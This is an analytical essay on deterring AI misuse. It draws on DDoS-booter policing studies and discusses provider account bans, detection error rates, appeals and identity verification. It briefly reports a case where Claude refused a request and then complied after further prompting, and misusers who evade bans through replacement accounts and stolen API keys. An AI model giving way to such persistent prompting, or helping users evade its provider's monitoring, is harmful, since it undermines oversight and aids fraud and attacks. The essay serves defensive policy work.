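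Providers have an advantage over the police because they can warn exactly the right person at the right moment. The closest precedent is Boston's Operation Ceasefire, in which police met members of violent gangs and told them that any serious violence would lead to every available legal penalty for the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Many cities copied the idea, although later evaluations of similar programmes found smaller effects than early ones did. The New Jersey fine trial and the Italian release also involved threats to particular people who knew what would trigger the penalty.

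An AI provider could similarly tell a user that it had flagged a particular request and would close the account if it flagged another. That seems more likely to work than a general announcement, though it also shows an attacker what the monitor noticed. The warning also has to be true, because if most people who ignore it keep their accounts, misusers will learn that the threat is empty, as British drivers did.

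### Whether a ban hurts enough

Certain detection deters little if the penalty is trivial. Suppose a provider catches every misuser (p = 1), but a banned person can replace the account for the equivalent of 20. The expected penalty is then 20, compared with 100 in the invented example of the decision rule, where the chance of a penalty was only 5 per cent.

Arrest deters partly because other people find out about it, but they usually don't find out about an account ban. An anonymous fraudster can lose an account without losing a job, a reputation or a friend. Nagin's conclusion that apprehension itself is what deters may therefore not apply when a provider detects misuse and only closes the account. It fits better when someone who matters to the user knows who they are, as when a company learns that an employee has been using its account to write malware.

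A provider also can't rely much on the finding that severity adds little, because it comes mostly from cases where courts added years to sentences that were already long. A ban is a light penalty, like New Jersey's few days in jail, and at that level a somewhat heavier penalty might deter many more people. Doubling a suspension from one year to two would probably add little deterrence. Making it hard to open another account could add a good deal more, because losing an account would then be a real loss instead of an inconvenience.

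Harsher and faster bans may mainly deter researchers and other harmless users, who need their accounts more than criminals do. Tyler argues that people's behaviour depends more on whether they see an authority as legitimate than on the threat of punishment, and that legitimacy depends largely on fair procedures, such as explaining decisions and letting people state their case. A provider that explains its bans and hears appeals might therefore get more cooperation from researchers and curious users, though this would probably have little effect on criminal gangs.

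### Whether the most dangerous people can be deterred

Deterrence works better for some crimes than for others. Entorf describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies in which fraud, tax evasion and speeding were among the offences that best fitted deterrence theory. The typical estimate for fraud was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, while for manslaughter and drug dealing it was zero. Tyler likewise finds that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for those committed in the heat of the moment.

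That is fairly encouraging for deterring AI-assisted fraud. If deterrence works on any misusers, it should work on petty fraudsters, as long as the penalty costs them more than a new account.

Crime research is much less encouraging about deterring mass violence. Tyler says that weighing advantages and disadvantages is not usually central to terrorism and that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to end it, though Tyler notes that this research is not well developed. State operators may weigh their decisions very carefully, but they have little to fear from foreign penalties.

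The threat of punishment fails to deter terrorism for a different reason than it fails to deter manslaughter. Someone who kills in a rage has not thought about the consequences, but someone trying to build a biological weapon has to plan for weeks or months. Such a person may ignore the penalty and still avoid a hosted model because monitoring would probably end the project, though they may then look for another method.

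Incapacitation may also work better against lone attackers than against ordinary criminals. When the police jail a drug dealer, another dealer can take over the business, which Tyler gives as a reason imprisonment has only a small effect on the general crime rate. Banning one petty fraudster probably leaves a similar opening for another. A lone attacker has no customers for anyone to take over, so an arrest can prevent the attack even if the threat of arrest did not deter the attacker.

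## What happened when police and platforms acted against online offences

The best-measured online offence is the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who need no technical skill. Most customers want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

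Like the less serious misusers of AI, booter customers commit a cheap, quick offence through an account with an online service, and few expect the police to care. Their behaviour is a poor guide to that of spies or terrorists. But researchers can count booter attacks week by week, which is much harder with jailbreak misuse, and police have tried arrests, prosecutions, seizures, warnings and fake booters.

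### Counting the attacks

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used two sets of figures on attacks. The first came from honeypots, decoy machines that imitate the badly configured servers booters use to amplify their traffic. A honeypot records the victim's address but doesn't pass the attack on. The second came from the booters, many of which advertise a running total of attacks. Operators could invent these totals, so the researchers tested them for signs of fabrication and excluded one booter whose numbers looked too round. The two sets correlated only moderately (0.47), but both had large drops at the same times.

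Attacks were increasing over the period and also rose in school holidays, so a simple comparison of the weeks before and after an arrest would be misleading. The researchers used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. Leaving out a separate term for Easter, their model was

log(expected attacks in week t) = a + b × t + month effect + c × D

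where a is a constant, b is the weekly growth, and D is 1 while an intervention is having an effect and 0 otherwise. They estimated b at 0.010, or growth of about 1 per cent a week. For an FBI operation in December 2018, c was −0.393. Since e to the power −0.393 is about 0.68, attacks ran about 32 per cent below what the model predicted without the operation.

Collier and colleagues first found the periods when attacks fell well below the trend, then matched them to events in the news, which makes the results less certain than they look. There were about a dozen such events in under three years, so even a random dip had a fair chance of falling near one. They acknowledge that something else may have caused the drops. The differences between countries offer some reassurance. For example, the arrests at a booter called Webstresser had no significant effect on attacks in Russia, where operators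 have less reason to fear extradition.

### Arrests, court cases and takedowns

Five events coincided with significant drops worldwide:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
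| FBI operation against 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, found no link between the length of a sentence and its deterrent effect. There was a drop around the well-publicised sentencing in the Mirai case, which concerned a network of hijacked devices, although the defendant received community service, home confinement and an order to pay $8.6 million rather than a prison term. There was no significant drop when a British court gave the teenage operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, 24 months in custody. The researchers suspect that other disruptions, such as large booters temporarily closing for unrelated reasons, caused the drops around the Mirai and vDOS cases.

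Arrests did little better. Police made 45 arrests in five campaigns, but the three campaigns with 38 of those arrests had no significant effect. The nine booter operators the researchers interviewed tended to assume that anyone the police caught had made mistakes they themselves would avoid. Customers in chat channels said the FBI had no interest in people like them. Nobody in the channels discussed sentencing, so harsher sentences could hardly have deterred the people using them.

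Taking down a single booter, Webstresser, worked briefly. It was the largest at the time, and smaller booters resold its attacks, so the takedown disrupted them too. Most of the market recovered within weeks as customers moved elsewhere. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The two longest effects came from actions that made booters harder to find. HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section after an FBI agent telephoned its owner. Customers had used the section to compare services, and it was the main place where operators advertised. The closure may not explain the whole effect, because police in several countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users during the 13 weeks it lasted. In December 2018 the FBI arrested three operators and seized domains, which took seven or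 eight working booters offline, including two of the three largest. Some of the people who ran booters' servers then quit, and one told the researchers that such tedious work was no longer worth the risk. Another research team also found a drop after this operation, but a smaller one, possibly because it looked at only four months and could not adjust for seasonal changes.

These actions raised the effort of an offence (C in the decision rule) and lowered its chance of success (S), which is closer to hardening than to deterrence. Fear of punishment probably mattered more to the few people running the servers than to their many customers. Closing a forum where people share jailbreaks, or a service that resells access to misusers, would be a comparable step against jailbreak misuse.

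### Seizing the same sites twice

Four years later, police tried a much larger campaign. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On May 5, 2023, it seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the sites, their customers and the number of attacks after the seizures.

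Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back after the first wave of domain seizures, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of those 11 had also lost a domain in the first wave. The returning sites looked much like the old ones but attracted 80 to 90 per cent less traffic. Some customers may not have found the new addresses, and others may have been wary of a site the police had seized before.

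The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The second had almost no measurable effect, perhaps because the less committed operators had already left and those who remained were better prepared.

Even the first wave's success is uncertain, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Vu and colleagues fitted a similar regression to four sets of attack counts and included a term for Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. Converting their coefficients to percentages gives these results:

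| Source of the counts | Change after the first wave | Change at Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, a network security company (attack types common among booters) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much in the year without a takedown as in the year with one. The data cover only two Christmases, so the model cannot cleanly separate the effect of the seizures from an ordinary holiday dip. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. They still think the seizures had some effect, because attacks fell significantly in all four datasets in 2022 and Netscout's count of these attacks reached its lowest level then.

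The campaign may have changed what people believed about the risk. HackForums users expressed more fear of arrest than five years earlier, and fewer claimed that booting was legal or that police ignored it. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had also set up fake booters that let visitors register and then showed them a warning. These sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, though interest faded within about a week of the peak. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary, argues that such sites can deter customers by making them wonder whether the next booter is run by the police. But attacks recovered as these doubts spread, so either the doubts were too weak or the people who had them were not the ones buying attacks.

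Some booters have survived for years. The US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser in September 2026, four years after it had lost a domain. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reported that security experts put its users at more than 550,000. That same month, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that law enforcement had had some effect, and that attacks might be becoming less frequent but were also becoming more intense. A fall in the number of attacks can therefore overstate the benefit of enforcement if the remaining offenders do more damage.

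### Warning people before they buy

The cheapest intervention was a set of Google adverts, which cost the NCA a few thousand pounds in total. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA used them to tell young people in Britain who searched for a booter that denial-of-service attacks were illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States, where the adverts did not run. They scaled both series to equal 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign, the British slope fell to −0.1 while the American slope rose to 6.8. British attacks began to grow again a few months after the adverts stopped. The researchers think the adverts put off new customers but had little effect on existing ones, who did not need to search for a booter.

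Their explanation is that many young customers believed booting was harmless and more or less legal, and the adverts corrected that belief. This is not quite deterrence in the usual sense. A similar warning would be less useful against AI-assisted fraud, because a fraudster already knows that fraud is a crime. It might work better on someone who thinks that jailbreaking a chatbot to harass a classmate is only a prank.

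The result did not hold up well elsewhere. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven later campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a country that ran a campaign with the change in similar countries that did not:

effect = (after − before, with adverts) − (after − before, without adverts)

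Five of the seven campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign but rose by 30 per cent during the second Dutch one. Even if no campaign had any effect, seven independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one significant result about 30 per cent of the time, so neither change is strong evidence by itself.

The adverts may still have worked. In Denmark attacks fell by an estimated 27 per cent, which would be a large effect for a few adverts, but the data were too noisy to distinguish the drop from chance. The researchers also knew only which country each attack hit, not where the customer lived. At one booter, 48 per cent of the attacks on the Netherlands came from within the country, so even a perfect Dutch campaign might have prevented only about half of them.

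During the British campaign, NCA officers were also visiting the homes of some young people they thought were at risk of offending, and running workshops for them. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the visits, or the visits and adverts together, may have caused the effect. The original finding rests on one campaign and mainly on one comparison country, so the seven later campaigns should count for more. Warning adverts are cheap enough to be worth trying, but a government should not expect them to stop an offence from becoming more common.

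### Warning people during the act

A warning shown during an offence should be harder to ignore than an advert the offender may have seen months earlier. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), criminologist David Maimon and colleagues tested such warnings by setting up computers for intruders to break into, only some of which displayed a banner once the intruder was inside. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768. The banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or return less often. Maimon and colleagues call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that people offend less without stopping altogether.

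Later experiments looked at what intruders did once inside a system. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested a message saying the system was under surveillance. Intruders who saw it were less likely to type commands during longer first visits. A further experiment, summarised in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, used 300 internet addresses at an American university. The banner made no difference to how often intruders who had gained administrator access used commands to look around the system. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, read these results as evidence that the warning did not deter intruders.

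A more basic problem is that many of the intruders may not have been people. *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things* (Vetterl, 2020) reports two year-long studies in which the warnings had no deterrent effect. Human attackers were orders of magnitude rarer than earlier researchers had assumed, and nearly all the activity came from automated programs. A program that scans the internet for weak passwords doesn't read warning banners, so they can't deter it. If the earlier experiments recorded mostly programs, their results are very weak evidence about deterrence, whichever way they came out.

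A warning worked much better on an ordinary website. In an experiment by Jeremy Prichard and colleagues, which Moneva and Leukfeldt describe, some warning messages halved visits to a "barely legal" pornography website. These visitors could presumably read the message and had little to lose by leaving, so they resemble a curious chatbot user more closely than a program breaking into a server does.

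### When companies act alone

Private companies have also cut off offenders without waiting for the police. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and their revenue fell even though operators began accepting Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite research showing that only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The PayPal customers had received no new threat of punishment, but paying had become more trouble. That put most of them off vDOS, though some may have gone to another booter. vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators.

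Bans on whole communities have had mixed results. HackForums succeeded in closing its booter section, since later attempts to build a replacement failed. The community scattered into small chat groups on Discord and Telegram. Discord often banned these groups quickly, and by the time of the 2022 seizures Telegram had become the main channel. Vu and colleagues also mention an online hate and harassment forum that recovered within a few months after several technology companies tried to shut it down in late 2022. A ban seems to work better on a community of casual customers than on one whose members are committed to it and to each other.

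### What an AI provider could do differently

Police had to infer the effect of their warnings from counts of attacks by people they could not identify. An AI provider that warns a user about a suspected jailbreak attempt can see whether that account tries again. The provider also doesn't need anyone else's permission to send the warning, whereas in Norway, Google ended the police campaign early because of an alleged breach of its advertising rules.

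The provider could also run the randomised experiment that police could not. When a filter blocks a suspected jailbreak, the provider could show a random half of users an ordinary refusal, and the other half a refusal with a warning that it had recorded the attempt and might close the account. If 20 per cent of users try again after an ordinary refusal, about 1,450 users in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 16 per cent. A large provider could probably collect that many cases quickly, and could then test different wordings. In the first Dutch campaign, the adverts that drew the most clicks appealed to what friends would think, not to the law, though Moneva and Leukfeldt caution that the most-clicked message may not be the one that changes behaviour.

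Vetterl's finding suggests that such a test needs careful interpretation. Much jailbreaking is automated, and a script that sends hundreds of variations will continue despite a threat in the model's reply. The provider would need to analyse automated accounts separately and warn their owners through a channel they would see, such as email. One former booter operator told Collier and colleagues that an email from US law enforcement had persuaded him to quit. He thought it frightened people to learn that someone was actively watching them.

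An AI provider that warned users would find it hardest to measure whether the harm had stopped. If warned users sent fewer suspicious requests, they might have given up, become better at hiding their purpose or moved to another service. Police faced the same difficulty after seizing booter sites, because visits to those sites and their replacements stayed low while attacks returned to their earlier level. At least a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites went to more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. Researchers noticed the recovery only because they were counting attacks across the whole internet. An AI provider's logs cover only its own service, so it would need reports from victims, police and other providers to find out whether a warning had prevented a fraud or sent the fraudster elsewhere.

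## Account bans in practice: who is caught, who returns, who is banned by mistake

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of jailbreak misuse, because many of the banned users were probably not misusers and some misusers held dozens of accounts.

### From flag to appeal

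At Anthropic, the process often starts with a classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as Claude models instructed or trained to spot particular kinds of violation. Several can monitor one conversation at once. A separate system checks uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file that let software recognise a copy.

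According to Anthropic's help page on appeals, the company warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For API customers, warnings depend on how much violating traffic the whole account produces. The page lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. Human investigators follow up the most worrying cases, but the company banned about 63,000 accounts a day in early 2026, so software must have made most of those decisions.

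A banned user can log in and submit an appeal form to Anthropic's Safeguards team. They can also delete the account or export their data, although the type of violation may limit what they can export. Anthropic sometimes pauses a whole organisation because of unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing can then ask for a review. Anthropic warns that replies may be slow after a recent product launch.

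OpenAI uses a similar sequence of automated monitoring, human review, warnings, bans and appeals. It said in 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, it sends the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers who can ban the account.

Account bans pose an additional problem for Google, because the account someone uses for its Gemini models may also hold their email and photographs. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google's standard approach is to warn people who misuse Gemini or its coding app, Antigravity, and then disable only that service.

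### What the ban totals count

Anthropic has published four half-yearly sets of figures. Dividing them gives the last two columns of this table:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
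| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

These bans cover more than misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. The total can therefore include people who made harmless requests from unsupported countries as well as people who asked Claude for malware.

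Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the regional rules to legal, regulatory and security risks. One risk is that authoritarian governments can force companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services. This is a reason to exclude a company regardless of how it uses the model, so a regional ban is not evidence that the user did anything harmful.

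Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic published the new total without explaining the increase. Part of the increase must come from the company's growth. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, about 12 times what it was a year earlier. But revenue also rises when existing customers spend more, so it is a poor measure of how many new accounts there were to ban.

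Anthropic's reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material about tripled over the same two periods, from 5,005 to 15,079. If that increase mostly reflects heavier use of Claude, growth in use explains less than half of the rise in bans. This comparison is rough because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and 2,018 of the later reports came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images.

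Anthropic already listed the wider grounds when it reported 1.45 million bans, so they cannot explain the jump by themselves. It may have enforced them more strictly afterwards. Bulk registration could also have contributed, because a reseller who opens 10,000 accounts can add 10,000 bans. The expansion of enforcement in August and September 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), came too late to affect these figures.

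The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from about 4 per cent in late 2024 to about 11 per cent in early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. It may also have issued more bans that users can easily show were mistaken, such as those based on a wrong guess about where they live.

If reviewers were right to overturn the 42,000 bans, at least 0.37 per cent of all bans were mistaken. If the 11 per cent of appeals that succeeded were typical of all bans, about 1.2 million would have been mistaken. The real number probably lies between 42,000 and 1.2 million, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. With 1,000 cases, it could measure an error rate of 2 per cent to within about one percentage point.

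### What investigators find, and how late

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers a tiny fraction of these bans. The company chose those cases because they were novel or serious. Several of the operations had run for weeks before the company stopped them.

A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, working entirely through stolen access keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole records of party members and donors. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who used a stolen key for about three weeks attacked other organisations with it, including a French retail chain. In both cases the traffic appeared to come from a legitimate customer, which probably made it harder to notice.

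Three weeks is a very long time in these attacks. In one ShinyHunters breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. In another, they used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that took a day to detect such an attack would be too late for the first victim, though it could protect the next one.

A ban can also come after the user no longer needs the model. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the ban did not affect the platform itself because it ran on local computers with local AI models.

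Anthropic does better against operations that need long preparation. It banned one commercial surveillance vendor's account while the project was still a pilot. It also caught several propaganda campaigns before they found an audience, because it could see their operators planning and writing the material before social media companies saw any posts. But most of the propaganda it found attracted little or no genuine attention, so these bans may have prevented little harm.

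The safeguards also performed unevenly. In one case linked to Chinese local security services, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Two people doing similar work could therefore have very different chances of being stopped.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The models' stronger safeguards may have driven attackers away, but some attacks may also have gone undetected. Anthropic could rule that out only if it knew how much misuse its investigators miss.

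### Why there is no catch rate

The catch rate is

caught / (caught + missed)

and a threat report supplies only the first number. If a provider catches 800 misusers, it may have caught 80 per cent of 1,000 or 8 per cent of 10,000. If it catches 1,600 the next year, detection may have improved or misuse may have doubled. For the same reason, a provider's ban total can't show whether its p, the chance of a penalty in the decision rule, is high enough to deter anyone.

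Anthropic's estimate of revenue from rule-breaking customers has the same gap. In documents for its planned share sale, the company said these customers had produced 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted or ended their access. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. EconoTimes explains that the estimate covers only the customers Anthropic identified. It also includes breaches of commercial terms, so much of the money may have come from unauthorised but harmless business. Still, customers can buy a great deal of service before the provider acts against them, and it earns money from them until then.

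Ecologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. A provider could do something similar with two independent sources of leads. If its own systems find n₁ operations, outsiders find n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a provider finds 80 operations, outside researchers find 20, and 8 are on both lists. The provider found 8 of the researchers' 20, which suggests that it catches about 40 per cent of operations and that there are about 200 in total. The true catch rate is probably lower, because careless operations are easier for everyone to find and careful ones may appear on neither list.

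Anthropic's report includes some of the data needed to estimate how many operations the company misses. Of its nine propaganda cases, seven began with the company's own detection or investigations. The other two began with outside tips, one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. Outsiders can evidently find operations that Anthropic has missed, but two out of nine is not its miss rate. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many of the other seven the outsiders had also found, and how many tips concerned accounts Anthropic had already banned.

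Random audits would be as likely to select a careful misuser as a careless one, but they are inefficient when misuse is rare. If 100 accounts in a million belong to misusers, reviewers who examined 10,000 random accounts would find only one misuser on average, assuming they recognised the misuse.

### Who comes back

A ban stops a misuser only while they stay away. A single operator, whom Anthropic located in Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts one after another to produce at least 300 false news stories.

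The company expected the operator to try again and built a detector for the operation's characteristic behaviour. The people behind the chikungunya platform had returned within days of their ban. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns investors in its share-sale filing that some banned customers may come back through replacement accounts.

The value of a ban depends on how quickly the provider catches someone and how long that person needs to get back in. If an account lasts L days on average before a ban and a replacement takes R days, the share of time the person has access is

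L / (L + R)

If a provider takes 21 days to notice misuse and ban the person responsible (L), and that person takes one day to return (R), they have access 95 per cent of the time, so the bans achieve very little. Cutting L to one day reduces access to 50 per cent, and so does raising R to 21 days. Doing both reduces it to under 5 per cent.

R is particularly short when a thief uses stolen keys. Cancelling a key protects the customer who owns it, but a thief with other keys can continue almost at once. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which resellers replace stolen keys as they stop working. The thief also has no account to lose, so F, the penalty in the decision rule, is close to zero.

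Providers can make returning harder by sharing information about banned users. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic to an operation producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. When companies share information this way, a person banned by one may lose access to several. That is useful if the original ban was correct, but one mistaken ban could shut an innocent person out of the whole market.

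### Why most flags can be wrong

When misuse is rare, most of the accounts that even a very accurate detector flags are innocent. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the misusers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 90 misusers' accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 12 is correct.

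In general, if b is the share of accounts that belong to misusers, s is the share of misusers the detector catches and f is the share of innocent accounts it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The same detector gives very different results for common and rare offences:

| Misusers per million accounts | Misusers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
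|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

Automatic bans may be tolerable for spam, which is common, but nearly everyone the same software flagged for planning a biological attack would be innocent, because so few users plan one. Providers are also most tempted to act on weak evidence for the rarest offences, since missing a real case could be catastrophic.

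A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per account is also hard to achieve, because each account has many exchanges and any of them could be wrongly flagged. Anthropic's best published filter flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. If those flags were spread at random across a million accounts with 100 exchanges each, nearly 50,000 accounts would have at least one.

Human review greatly reduces mistaken bans. If reviewers cleared 95 per cent of the innocent people in the original example and confirmed 90 per cent of the misusers, the provider would ban 81 misusers and 50 innocent people, so nearly four bans in ten would still be mistaken. To reduce mistaken bans to one in 100 while still banning 81 misusers, the reviewers would have to clear all but one of the 1,000 innocent people.

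Waiting for a second flag before banning someone protects fewer innocent people than simple arithmetic suggests, because false flags are not independent. A virologist whose work triggered the detector on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday. If the two flags were independent, the provider would still catch 81 misusers and would flag only one innocent person twice. But if half of the 1,000 innocent people flagged the first time were flagged because of their jobs, about 500 of them would get a second flag. This is a serious weakness of rules that ban people for repeated violations.

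### Bans that hit the wrong person

On November 28, 2026, a software developer named Noah posted a picture of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. He said Antigravity had required an identity check before he could use its models, and that Google banned the account while he was trying to complete the check. Google restored the account within a day. According to Sharma, the company called the suspension a mistake by automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said it had nothing to do with AI use.

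If that explanation is right, the case was not a failure of jailbreak detection. It alarmed AI users because someone mistakenly banned by Google can lose email, photographs and the means to reset passwords on other sites, as well as the useful tool they would lose with a Claude account. Google's policy of disabling only the AI service applies to people who break its AI rules, so it does not protect someone whom a different security system locks out of their whole account.

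Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that same weekend that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays video makers. He did not say he had lost his whole Google account, though many people who shared the story assumed he had.

Noah's quick recovery is not typical either. A Google DeepMind employee had answered publicly and promised to fix the problem, whereas most people have only an appeal form. Google said it would let more users recover suspended accounts by text message, which should help when the only doubt is who is logging in. It would not help someone whom a provider suspects of misuse, because confirming their identity doesn't show that their request was harmless.

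Some bans are hard to classify as right or wrong. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. A passport shows citizenship, not where someone lives, so a regional rule applied this way could exclude a Russian who has emigrated to a supported country. A ban on someone living in Russia would follow the rules even if that person had only used Claude for homework, but like the first ban, it would have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

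### Reasons, appeals and European law

People can't contest a ban effectively unless they know what they supposedly did. A biologist who has asked 500 questions can't tell from "You violated our Usage Policy" which ones led to the ban. A provider that doesn't want to reveal what its monitors detected could still name the rule and the date of the conversation.

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes some duties of this kind. A company that hosts users' content must give specific reasons when it closes an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms, and must disclose whether it used automation to make the decision. Online platforms, which distribute content to the public, must also let users complain for free for at least six months, and may not rely on software alone to decide complaints. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body.

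It is unclear how much this helps chatbot users. Anthropic treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act, so someone banned over a private conversation can't assume that all these rights apply. The EU's data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and usually lets people ask for a human to intervene. A ban might count as significant for a researcher who loses months of work, but probably not for a casual user.

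Reviewing appeals properly also takes a lot of labour. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 64 people working full-time. Ten minutes may be enough to check where someone lives, but it's not enough to decide whether a long series of questions about toxins came from a pharmacologist or from someone planning to poison people.

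Whether a provider suspends an account before or after reviewing it matters as much as the quality of the review. Suspending first stops a real attack sooner, but it locks out every innocent user until the review is done. That is easier to defend for a suspected weapons project than for a suspected breach of the commercial terms, where a warning and a few days to reply would usually do little harm.

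### Whether unfair bans weaken compliance

In the decision rule, a few mistaken bans hardly reduce deterrence. What deters a person from misuse is the extra risk it brings, which is

(p for a misuser − p for an innocent user) × F

If every flag from the detector in the example led to a ban, misuse would raise a person's risk of a ban from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent. The small chance of a mistaken ban would barely weaken deterrence. But if a virologist had a 30 per cent chance of a ban however carefully they behaved, misuse would add only 60 percentage points of risk, a third less than for other people. Mistaken bans weaken deterrence most in the fields where they are concentrated, which include those where misuse could do the most damage.

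Mistaken bans may do more harm by changing how honest people use their accounts. After the Google suspension, the programmer Steve Yegge said he wouldn't consider using a Google model again for months. Sharma reports that many developers planned to keep Gemini away from their main accounts, and that some suggested creating a throwaway account to try new models. These remarks were made on social media during a bad weekend for Google, so they don't show how many people followed through, but they fit Tyler's view that people cooperate less with an authority they consider unfair.

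If honest users did switch to throwaway accounts, bans would become less effective. The threat of a ban would deter fewer people from breaking the rules, because they would lose almost nothing if their account were banned. The provider would also find it harder to recognise a banned misuser who had come back, because new accounts with no history would be common among innocent users too.

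## Identity verification: what it adds and whom it shuts out

Identity verification makes a ban harder to escape. A provider that has checked a banned user's passport can refuse to accept it again, so a new email address is no longer enough to get back in. In the earlier example, an attacker facing both a hardened model and good detection succeeded 18 per cent of the time with ten accounts and 2 per cent with one.

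Verifying identity also makes heavier penalties possible. Suppose a provider catches 5 per cent of misusers and a replacement account costs them the equivalent of 20, so the expected penalty is 1. If verification keeps banned users out for good, and they value access at 500, the expected penalty rises to 25. If the provider can also name them to a court, and they would pay 10,000 to avoid that, it rises to 525, which is more than the expected benefit of 500 in the invented example of the decision rule.

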